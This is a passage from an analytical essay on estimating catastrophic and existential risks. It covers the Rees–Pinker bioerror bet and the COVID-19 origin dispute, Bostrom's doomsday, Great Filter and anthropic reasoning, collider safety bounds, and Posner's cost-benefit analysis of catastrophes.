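In 2002, Rees bet $1,000 that by 2020 a single case of bioterror or bioerror, his word for a biological accident, "will have killed a million people", as New York Press' *Smile!* (2014) quotes the book. He told the South China Morning Post that he hoped to lose the bet (*Doomsday prophet places a bet against the odds*).

Rees posted the prediction on Long Bets, a website the Long Now Foundation (2020) founded in 2002 to make people accountable for their forecasts. A prediction there becomes a bet when somebody challenges it, and the winnings go to a charity of the winner's choice. Steven Pinker challenged Rees's prediction in 2017, for a stake of $400. Pinker was a Harvard psychologist who had written two books on the long decline of violence, poverty and disease.

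On Long Bets, Rees worded his prediction differently than in the book. He predicted that bioterror or bioerror would cause "one million casualties in a single event" within a six-month period beginning by the end of 2020. *Better Long* (Ostertag, 2020) reproduces the detailed terms. The count would be the highest figure from the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or "BPHS", presumably a British health body. Casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, but not people who died indirectly.

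"Casualties" is a much easier threshold to reach than "killed". If an escaped virus put a million people in hospital within six months and killed 50,000 of them, Rees would win on Long Bets but the prediction in his book would be false. The six-month limit, however, makes the bet harder to win. A slow epidemic that killed a million people over ten years would fit the book's wording but might never cause a million casualties in any six months.

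Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that Long Bets also accepts only even odds. Pinker therefore had reason to accept if he thought the chance of a million casualties was below 50 per cent. Somebody who put it at 30 per cent, which would be frightening, should still have bet against Rees.

### Why Pinker bet against him

Pinker thought people overestimate the risk of disasters they can easily imagine. He also thought they see pessimists as serious and responsible, and optimists as naive. He noted that most predictions of doom had failed, including the one that computers would crash at the start of 2000.

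He then pointed out that no biological attack or accident had ever come close to a million casualties. In the largest attack he counted, the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon had made 751 people ill and killed none. Letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States in 2001, and a leak of anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant had killed 66. He added that very few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug. Those who try, he argued, tend to fail because of mishaps, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance.

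Rees gave his answer in *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021), an article he and Pinker wrote for the *New Statesman*. He accepted that life had been getting better, but compared the trend to a financial market, where one crash can wipe out many years of gains. Most of the risk from pandemics comes from rare and extreme events, so a long run of small incidents is weak evidence about the worst case. Pinker agreed that pandemics and wars follow this pattern, but he and Rees disagreed about how unlikely the worst case was.

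Pinker's case was much stronger against bioterror than against bioerror. Only his point about the lack of precedents really applied to accidents, which require neither a wish to kill nor exceptional skill. The risk of an accident depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous germs and how safely they do it. Rees and Pinker counted many hundreds of such laboratories, and noted that foot-and-mouth disease had escaped from one at Pirbright in England in 2007.

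### COVID-19

The bet had less than a year to run when COVID-19 spread around the world. Matt Ridley's *Wuhan wager* (The Spectator, 2024) counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. Deaths therefore passed the threshold in the second half of the year, even without counting people who survived a stay in hospital.

This did not make Rees the winner, because he had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. Pinker won if the virus jumped to people from an animal, perhaps at the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped, and Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory such as the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses.

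Neither man had foreseen such a dispute, and the terms did not say what evidence would settle it or how to treat some awkward cases. For example, a researcher might have caught an unmodified virus from a bat while collecting samples. That would probably count as bioerror because it would be a research accident, but it would have little to do with the engineered germs Rees had warned about.

The bet came due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees immediately agreed by email that they could not dismiss a lab leak and should wait for better evidence. By June, when their article appeared, the idea of a leak had gained support. They cited the journalist Nicholas Wade, who had reported that the Wuhan Institute did gain-of-function research, that three of its workers had fallen ill in autumn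 2019 and that nobody had found the animal source. They still said most experts thought an animal origin more likely, and warned that the bet might never be settled.

### How the bet ended

In 2022 they agreed on a substitute test, under which Rees would win if at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said by the end of 2024 that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that they had taken the test and the deadline from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The wording fits the Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), which resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the rule both men had accepted. The Long Now Foundation judges bets on its site, but it does not appear to have published a ruling on this one.

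Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, had argued a few weeks before the deadline that the wrong man was about to win. He went through the 11 agencies and found that almost none was likely to give an opinion. The CDC had taken no position, and neither had its counterparts in Europe, Canada, Japan and elsewhere. China's agency would never accuse a Chinese laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed. Ridley was right about the agencies. Because silence counted as a win for Pinker, the test measured whether health officials would commit themselves in public and gave almost no evidence of where the virus came from.

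His argument that Rees deserved to win is weaker. It rests mainly on the virus's furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its outer protein that human enzymes can cut, which helps the virus infect cells. The year before the outbreak, Wuhan scientists were part of a plan to put such a site into a bat virus of the same family. In 2019 a virus of that family with such a site appeared for the first time, in Wuhan, and nobody found infected animals. The coincidence is striking, but the plan was part of a grant application that the US defence research agency DARPA turned down, and no one has shown that the work went ahead.

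Both men were closer to Ridley's view than the result suggests. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin", and that he hoped nobody would ever find out, because having someone to blame would worsen relations between the United States and China. Pinker put the probability of a leak at 0.6. In his letter to the magazine a week later, he said that arguments from both sides had influenced him and that his winning would not answer the scientific question.

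The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. In January 2025 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalyzed existing evidence and still considered both a laboratory and an animal origin plausible. In June 2025 an independent group that advised the WHO leaned toward an animal origin. In University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, a reprint of an article from the journal *Nature*, 23 of the group's members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though they had not received all the information they had requested.

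Some researchers claim much more certainty. Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, put the odds in favour of a laboratory accident at 14,900 to 1. He estimated how much more likely each of four pieces of evidence would be after an accident than after an animal spillover, then multiplied the four ratios, which were 2.3, 20, 27 and 12. The method is standard, but any errors in the ratios are multiplied too. If each of the three larger ratios were five times too high, the odds would drop to about 120 to 1, and critics of the leak theory would dispute the ratios by far more than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reported in 2026 that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, still favoured an animal origin about as much as they had two years earlier.

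Even proof of a leak would support only part of what Rees predicted. It would show that one laboratory accident can kill millions, which was the idea behind bioerror. But Rees's main argument was about small groups and individuals, and the Wuhan Institute is a large government laboratory with trained staff. He had predicted on Long Bets that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, but in his 2014 lecture he said only that millions would be able to misuse biotechnology "one day". No terrorist had killed anywhere near millions of people by the deadline.

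Biologists now have a tool that Rees did not have in mind when he made the bet. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, an opinion article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Guerra (2026) pointed out that scientists had recently used AI to produce new viruses. She called for several layers of defence before anyone uses the same methods to make a working weapon. Rees's argument depends on whether such tools let untrained people do what only professional laboratories have done so far.

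## How can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

Rees could bet on his prediction, but Bostrom pointed out that a bet on human extinction makes no sense because the winner would never get paid. There are also no past human extinctions to count.

Bostrom's 2002 paper described two ways to estimate the chance of an existential disaster. The direct method is to list the possible disasters and add up their estimated probabilities. The indirect method is to infer humanity's prospects from general facts about the world, such as the absence of any sign of aliens.

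### Adding up the disasters

The direct method is to subtract the total probability of the disasters from one, which gives the chance of reaching a posthuman future. As with Leslie's list, the hard part is finding the probabilities. Bostrom wanted to know, for example, how much harder it would be to build a worldwide defence against self-copying machines than to build one such machine, and how long governments could restrict the technology. He could only guess at the answers, so he ranked the disasters instead of giving each a number.

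Fiction may also distort such guesses. Bostrom suspected that a future seems more realistic when it resembles the plot of a film or novel, an effect he named "good-story bias". Few films show everyone dying suddenly and without warning, because heroes defeating an army of robots make a better story. Yet Bostrom thought sudden extinction might be much more probable. He suggested raising estimates for dull disasters and lowering them for dramatic ones.

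This was a conjecture, and it does not indicate how large the correction should be. The psychological studies he reviewed were about personal risks and gave mixed results. In one survey, 94 per cent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, which suggests that people are too optimistic about themselves. But people were also widely thought to overestimate well-publicized dangers such as plane crashes.

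### The silent sky

Bostrom liked indirect arguments because they do not depend on guesses about particular technologies. One such argument starts from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of life elsewhere in a universe with so many planets. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space must be extremely improbable. He called this step the Great Filter.

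Suppose a billion planets started out like the Earth and none has produced a visible civilization. The chance of a planet completing every step to that point is then probably no more than about one in a billion. If the chance of evolving intelligent life is already that low, humanity has passed the filter and the remaining steps could be easy. But if one planet in a thousand evolves intelligent life, about a million planets have reached humanity's present stage and none has spread visibly. Something would then stop nearly all of them, and it might stop humanity too.

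For this reason, Bostrom thought that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, and that finding complex animals would be worse. Either discovery would mean that the early steps were fairly easy, which would make a filter in humanity's future more likely.

Several past steps could be the improbable one, including the appearance of the first self-copying molecules, complex cells and sexual reproduction. These took a very long time to appear, but a step can be slow without being improbable. Oxygen breathing, for example, evolved late because microbes needed hundreds of millions of years to fill the air with oxygen, which was almost bound to happen eventually.

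The filter also need not be a disaster, since civilizations might survive for billions of years without colonizing space, or might colonize it in ways that telescopes cannot detect. Bostrom concluded that, given what biologists knew, one could not infer much about humanity's chances from the argument.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Leslie had used to raise his estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, starts from a person's place in the order of all human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a short future in which 200 billion people will ever live and a long one in which 200 trillion will, and that the known hazards make the short future 5 per cent likely.

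The argument then asks people to think of themselves as random members of the whole human race. If 200 billion people ever live, the chance of having any particular birth rank, such as 100 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion. If 200 trillion ever live, it is 1 in 200 trillion. So the actual rank is 1,000 times more likely if the future is short. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies the original odds by this factor:

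| | Short future | Long future |
|---|---|---|
| People who will ever live | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Probability before considering birth rank | 5% | 95% |
| Chance of being the 100 billionth person | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Probability after considering birth rank | 98% | 2% |

The argument turns a small worry into near-certainty without any new information about wars or viruses. Most people who hear it think it must be wrong, but they disagree about where the mistake is.

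The main objection is that the argument uses a person's birth rank as evidence but ignores the fact that the person exists. A long future contains 1,000 times as many people as a short one, so a random possible person is 1,000 times as likely to exist in it. If existence counts as evidence, it favours the long future by the same factor by which birth rank favours the short one, and the probability of a short future returns to 5 per cent. Philosophers call the premise that existence counts in this way the self-indication assumption. Awkwardly, anyone who accepts it can become almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains an enormous number of observers.

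*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the doomsday argument against this objection. It claims that favouring populous universes does not defeat the argument once one allows for the different ways observers could be spread through space. It also puts the present risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 per cent a year. At that rate, the risk over a century would be about 18 per cent.

Bostrom, by contrast, thought the argument might be sound in theory but that humanity's situation did not meet all the conditions for applying it. He did not spell out those conditions in his 2002 paper, though he acknowledged that nobody had solved the problem of the "reference class", the group from which people should regard themselves as a random sample. The argument's conclusion depends heavily on which group is chosen. If the group includes only beings like present humans, an early birth rank suggests only that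 there will not be many more such beings. They could die out or have trillions of posthuman descendants who belong to a different group.

Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, considers a version of the doomsday argument that replaces birth rank with importance. People alive now seem to live at a crucial point in history, but it would be surprising for them to be among the most important people who will ever exist. If humanity ends soon, they have less future to influence, so their position is less of a coincidence. Mogensen thinks that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, but that people can still resist its conclusion.

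### Simulated ancestors

Bostrom put more trust in his own simulation argument. If one civilization in a thousand reached posthumanity, and each of those ran a million detailed simulations of its ancestors' history, there would be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one. A person who couldn't tell them apart should then be about 99.9 per cent confident of being in a simulation.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions and accept that either almost no civilization like ours reaches posthumanity, or almost none of those that do run many such simulations. Bostrom called the result pessimistic because it rules out many of the futures people hope for, in which free individuals with vast resources and human-like motives fill the world.

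It is a rather weak argument about extinction, though. Posthuman societies might ban these simulations or find them boring, and then nothing follows about how long humanity will last. The argument also gives no probability for any of the three possibilities, so it can't provide an estimate of the total risk.

### What survival can prove

Bostrom also warned against the more familiar reassurance that humanity has survived everything so far. Even if disasters destroy life on most Earth-like planets, anyone who looks back at their planet's history will be on one where life survived. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone alive to observe them.

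Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, tried to measure the effect. Their example was an eruption like the one at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to around 1,000. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 worlds have an eruption, and people survive in only 50 of those and in all 500 of the others. Of the 550 worlds with survivors, 50, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 per cent, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio, the overconfidence factor, is (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*, where *P* is the chance of an eruption and *Q* is the chance of surviving one.

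The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and his co-authors concluded that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They thought the bias affected estimates for asteroids, giant eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, because those estimates rely largely on traces found on Earth. Evidence from beyond the Earth can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can study the surrounding part of the galaxy to estimate how often stars or black holes pass close to planetary systems, and this evidence does not depend on whether the Earth survived.

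In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that there is no such bias. The factor of 5.5 compares a known chance with the frequency that survivors will typically observe, but people who study the geological record know the observed frequency and want to work out the chance. To do that, they also have to count their survival as evidence, because humans are much more likely to have survived if eruptions are rare.

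Suppose survivors find one eruption in 11 periods and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 50 per cent or 1 in 11. If they consider only how likely survivors are to have such a record, a single eruption favours the 50 per cent chance by about 4 to 1. But the chance that people survive all 11 periods is about 0.14 per cent if the chance of an eruption is 50 per cent, and 39 per cent if it is 1 in 11, so survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Together, these favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1, exactly the result survivors would get by treating the eruptions like ordinary coin flips.

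Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. She would treat the record of eruptions as ordinary evidence. A human who knows the same facts has no other evidence about eruptions, so it is hard to see why the two should reach different estimates.

This reasoning seems right, aside from one disputed step, which is how people should treat the bare fact of being a particular observer.

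Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about that step. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100.

If Thomas is right, the past gives useful information about natural hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 7 in 100,000 chance of ending the species each year, its chance of lasting this long would be about one in a million. But the same record is almost no help in estimating the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which people have had for less than a century. Bostrom, too, expected most of the danger to come from human activities.

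### Particle colliders

Physicists had to use such reasoning when they built machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000, and the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up some years later at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision might knock space into a lower energy state, as Leslie had described, or create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.

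They also feared "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary atoms lack. A strangelet would be dangerous only if such matter were stable, could carry a negative charge, formed in the collider and survived long enough to slow down. It might then absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet. There were strong theoretical reasons to doubt the first three conditions. But the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson thought repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough to calm people's fears.

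The Moon's survival was better reassurance, because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking it for 4.5 billion years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. In 1983, Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut had applied the same argument to the stability of space.

The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray that hits the Moon keeps moving fast and might pass straight through, while two beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost at rest. A team led by the CERN physicist Alvaro de Rújula therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down, end up inside newly formed stars and blow the stars apart, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen.

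Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, examined the resulting bounds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He multiplied each by the world population of about six billion:

| Bound for ten years of RHIC | Highest probability of disaster | Expected deaths at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| CERN team, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven team, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
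| Brookhaven team, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven team, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. But the CERN team had called its bound safe and stringent, and said that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time, though, a 1 in 50 million risk every ten years would add up to about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven team had said that an earlier bound of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew such remarks after Kent criticized them.

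For comparison, Kent used a British safety standard for nuclear waste, which limits the risk of killing about five people to one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year. Counting future generations as well would lower it to about 1 in 10^22.

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent's method does need care, because the probabilities are upper bounds and the true risk may well be zero. His figure of 120 deaths is what the evidence from the stars cannot rule out, not a prediction. But the CERN team had offered that evidence as sufficient reassurance on its own, and Kent was right that it was not. The Brookhaven team later stressed that its theoretical arguments were convincing by themselves, and Kent accepted that this might be a defensible position.

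In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom raised a further problem, the selection effect. If a cosmic ray had destroyed the Earth or the Moon, there might be nobody here to notice. They could point to other planets and very old stars, still intact, as evidence against disasters caused by strangelets or black holes. But a change in the state of space would spread at the speed of light, so people could never see it coming.

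Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to estimate how often planet-destroying events happen. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, they calculated with 99.9 per cent confidence that such events strike a given place less than once per billion years. The Brookhaven team had estimated that the potentially dangerous collisions happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature as in colliders, which puts the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

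This bound is reassuring by most standards, though still about 1,000 times above Kent's limit. Thomas thinks the calculation was unnecessary and that a simpler one, which counts the survival of life as evidence, gives a somewhat stronger bound.

### When the safety argument is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the reasoning behind them is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens when one drops that assumption. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

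P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is flawed. The first part of the sum is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

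Making the reported figure smaller barely lowers the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told an Oxford conference that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was below 1 in 10^40. Even with that figure, the same two chances of 1 in 1,000 would still give a total of one in a million.

Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN team's argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. Physicists have also made serious mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954 fallout from the American Castle Bravo bomb killed a Japanese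 fisherman. The bomb had exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

Ord and his co-authors counted the selection effect as another example, since RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected its safety argument. If Thomas is right, the argument needed no correction and the mistake was Tegmark and Bostrom's, but experts still published an error about the safety of the planet.

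The method's weak point is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument for safety is flawed. Most flawed arguments for safety are probably about things that are safe anyway. If this chance were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Ord and his co-authors admitted that nobody really knows what value to use. Their formula is useful for showing when a tiny probability shouldn't be trusted, but it can't provide a better estimate.

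They were more persuasive in arguing that a safety case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments, because all of them would have to fail. In a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued first that any black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. Finally, Mangano and Giddings argued that any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

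The Large Hadron Collider has not caused a disaster, but this proves little by itself. Seventeen years of continuous running without one would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual risk above about 16 per cent.

### Bostrom's 25 per cent

After going through the direct and indirect methods, Bostrom gave his own estimate of the probability that an existential disaster "will do us in". He wrote that setting it below 25 per cent "would be misguided" and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and said he had no room to explain the details.

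Leslie also gave no deadline, whereas Rees gave the odds of a lesser setback by 2100. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* notes that studies in this field differ in how severe a disaster they consider, as Leslie and Rees did.

None of Bostrom's arguments produces the 25 per cent figure. He had not assigned probabilities to individual disasters, thought the Great Filter provided little evidence, and refused to apply the doomsday argument. The figure expresses how confident he was after considering all of this. Such judgements can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough and disputed expert opinions, because doing nothing is also a choice. But calling a lower estimate "misguided" goes further than doubting it, because it implies that someone who chose 10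 per cent on the same evidence would be making a mistake. Bostrom did not show what that mistake would be.

As with Rees's odds, the years since publication hardly test the claim. If the 25 per cent risk were spread evenly over two centuries, humanity would have had about a 97 per cent chance of surviving the first 24 years. Someone who thought there was no risk would have predicted survival only slightly more confidently.

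A critic could do better by examining the individual disasters. Bostrom's four lists have 23 entries, including the catch-alls. If all were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 1.2 per cent for the total to reach 25 per cent. But he thought several of them very unlikely, so a few must account for most of the risk. Four such disasters would each need a probability of about 7 per cent. Good evidence that self-copying machines are impossible, or that people could always rebuild after a nuclear war, would therefore count against his figure. So would evidence that the Great Filter lies in the past. Signs of independently evolved life on Mars would support his figure.

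Bostrom added that the subject would deserve very serious attention even if the probability of an existential catastrophe were only about 1 per cent, because so much was at stake.

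## Can cost-benefit analysis handle the end of the world?

Bostrom wanted countries to share the cost of preventing existential disasters, but he did not work out how much they should spend. Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, proposed a method in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He was a founder of law and economics, a field in which scholars evaluate legal rules by their costs and benefits, and he applied the same approach to disasters that could end civilization.

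Posner sorted catastrophes into four classes and studied one case from each. He chose asteroids from the natural disasters, a collider accident from the scientific ones, abrupt climate change from the side effects of economic activity, and bioterrorism from the deliberate attacks. He left out volcanoes and natural pandemics because he considered them too small, and self-copying machines and superintelligent robots because he thought they were decades away.

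Posner thought people neglected such dangers partly because of what he called "imagination cost". He told a Washington seminar that these hazards were too weird for most people to take seriously, according to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, noticed that Posner had changed his position. He had long defended the assumption that people choose rationally, but now recommended cost-benefit analysis partly to correct their irrationality.

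### Working backwards from the budget

Cost-benefit analysis normally multiplies the probability of a disaster by the loss it would cause, then compares the result with the cost of prevention. Posner often had no reliable probability, so he worked backwards from the budget, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. If a government spends *E* a year to prevent a disaster that would cost *L*, the spending implies an annual probability of *E* / *L*. If the real probability seems much higher, the government is spending too little.

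Annual spending on the asteroid threat was about $4 million. Posner assumed that an asteroid 10 kilometres across would kill all six billion people then alive. He doubled the toll to allow for future lives and valued each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. Spending of $4 million a year would equal the expected loss if the annual probability of a strike were 1 in 150 million. Such asteroids strike about once every 50 to 100 million years, so the spending looked roughly right or slightly low.

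An asteroid two kilometres across would kill perhaps 1.5 billion people. Posner valued these lives at $2 million each, for a loss of $3 quadrillion. Given that loss, annual government spending on the asteroid threat implied a probability of 1 in 750 million a year. The estimated probability was about 3,000 times higher, at 1 in 250,000.

The fullest examination of these sums is by the law professor Edward Parson, in the *Journal of Economic Literature*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, supplies the estimates in the last column of this table, including his own guess for bioterrorism:

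| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid | $4 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50–100 million |
| 2 km asteroid | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Abrupt warming (US losses) | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 |
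| Bioterrorism (US losses) | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |

Posner's book gave the climate figure as 1 in 388,000, but Parson found an arithmetical error that had made American spending on climate change look ten times less adequate than it was. Parson also added $3 billion of spending on energy technology, which Posner had missed, and assumed the disaster would happen a few decades in the future. The implied probability then rose to about 1 in 10,000 a year, and existing spending looked about right or up to ten times too low.

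The method's result also depends on what counts as prevention. *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a Reason report on one of Posner's talks, asked why he had counted only $2 billion against bioterrorism, when intelligence services, the armed forces and medical research also reduce the danger. It guessed that total spending implied a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With a loss of $1 quadrillion, that would mean spending between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. The objection is fair, but the guess was probably too high, since the upper figure is more than the whole American defence budget of the time.

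### The price of a life

Posner estimated the cost of an asteroid killing everyone at $600 trillion, but the cost of one killing a quarter of humanity at five times that. The estimate for extinction is lower because he cut the value of a life about a hundredfold whenever the yearly probability of death was below one in a million.

Economists work out the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Parson accepted this method but not Posner's cut in the value of a life for very small risks. At $5 million a life, a person would pay $5 to remove a risk of one in a million, but with the cut would pay only about five cents to remove a very slightly smaller risk.

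Posner gave three reasons for the cut: studies of people's choices did not cover risks this small, people tend to ignore such risks, and the value people put on safety changes when risks become very large, so it might also change when they become very small. Parson rejected all three. He replied that researchers could hardly observe choices worth a few dollars at most, that people often exaggerate tiny risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded, and that in standard models the value of a life is constant for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

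Removing the cut strengthens Posner's case on asteroids. At $5 million a life, the 10-kilometre asteroid would cost $60 quadrillion. The $4 million budget would then imply a probability of only 1 in 15 billion a year, which is at least 150 times too low.

Some critics objected to putting any price on extinction. Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, called the $600 trillion figure perhaps the greatest unintentional *reductio ad absurdum* of Posner's school of economics. The sum was more than ten times the world's yearly output, so nobody could pay it. But Posner used it only to value small changes in probability, and any government that decides how many telescopes to build implicitly puts some value on the lives they might save.

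### The collider sum

Posner did an ordinary cost-benefit calculation for the collider at Brookhaven. He assumed it would produce benefits worth $250 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, the benefits were worth about $2.1 billion at the start. The machine cost $1.7 billion, leaving a net benefit of about $400 million.

He then added the risk that the collider would destroy the Earth, which he put at one in ten million a year, between the upper bounds from the two teams of physicists. One ten-millionth of $600 trillion is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the life of the machine. This turned the net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of about $100 million.

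Parson showed how easily this result could be reversed:

| Assumptions | Cost of the risk over ten years | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's figures | $500 million | Loss of about $100 million |
| CERN team's bound, 1 in 500 million a year | $10 million | Gain of about $400 million |
| Brookhaven team's lowest bound, 1 in 500 billion a year | $10,000 | Gain of about $400 million |
| Posner's probability, $5 million a life | $50 billion | Loss of about $50 billion |
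| No risk, benefits of $200 million a year | None | About zero |

All of these assumptions were defensible. Posner suspected that the collider's benefits might be close to zero, in which case it was a bad investment even without the risk. Parson thought people would decide such questions by whether they valued prudence or the pursuit of knowledge more, and would choose their numbers afterwards. The calculation was still useful because it showed that the probability of disaster mattered most. Nobody could judge whether the collider was worth running without a much better estimate of that probability, and Posner had taken his from upper bounds, which are a poor guide to the likely value.

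### Total and marginal effects

Parson's most important criticism applies to inverse cost-benefit analysis in general. The method compares total spending with the total expected loss, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know how much the next dollar would reduce the risk.

Suppose the yearly probability of a disaster depends on spending, so that *P* = *k* / *E*^*a*. The number *a* measures how well spending works. If *a* is 1, doubling the budget halves the risk. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the budget cuts the risk by only about 7 per cent. The best budget makes the sum of spending and expected loss, *E* + *PL*, as small as possible, and at that point:

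*E* / *L* = *a* × *P*

Posner's rule leaves out *a*, so it is correct only when *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.1, a government that spends the right amount will appear to be spending a tenth of what it should.

The two-kilometre asteroid shows the opposite problem. A 1 in 250,000 chance each year of losing $3 quadrillion is an expected loss of $12 billion a year, and under Posner's rule the budget should approach that figure. But if telescopes and a deflection system could remove nearly all the danger for $200 million a year, most of the $12 billion would be wasted. And if nothing could stop a particular disaster, the right budget for preventing it would be zero, however terrible it was.

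Parson was fairly forgiving about this, because Posner had used the rule only where the two probabilities were far apart. A 3,000-fold gap, as with the smaller asteroid, is good evidence that more spending would be worthwhile if there is still something useful to buy. In that case there was plenty, since astronomers wanted new telescopes and nobody was developing a way to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

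### What the book got right

Parson called the book "a mess of facts and ideas" but found three of its main claims persuasive: the dangers are real, they receive too little attention, and governments should do more about them. He also thought it valuable for a prominent conservative to recommend a tax on greenhouse gas emissions and powerful new international agencies.

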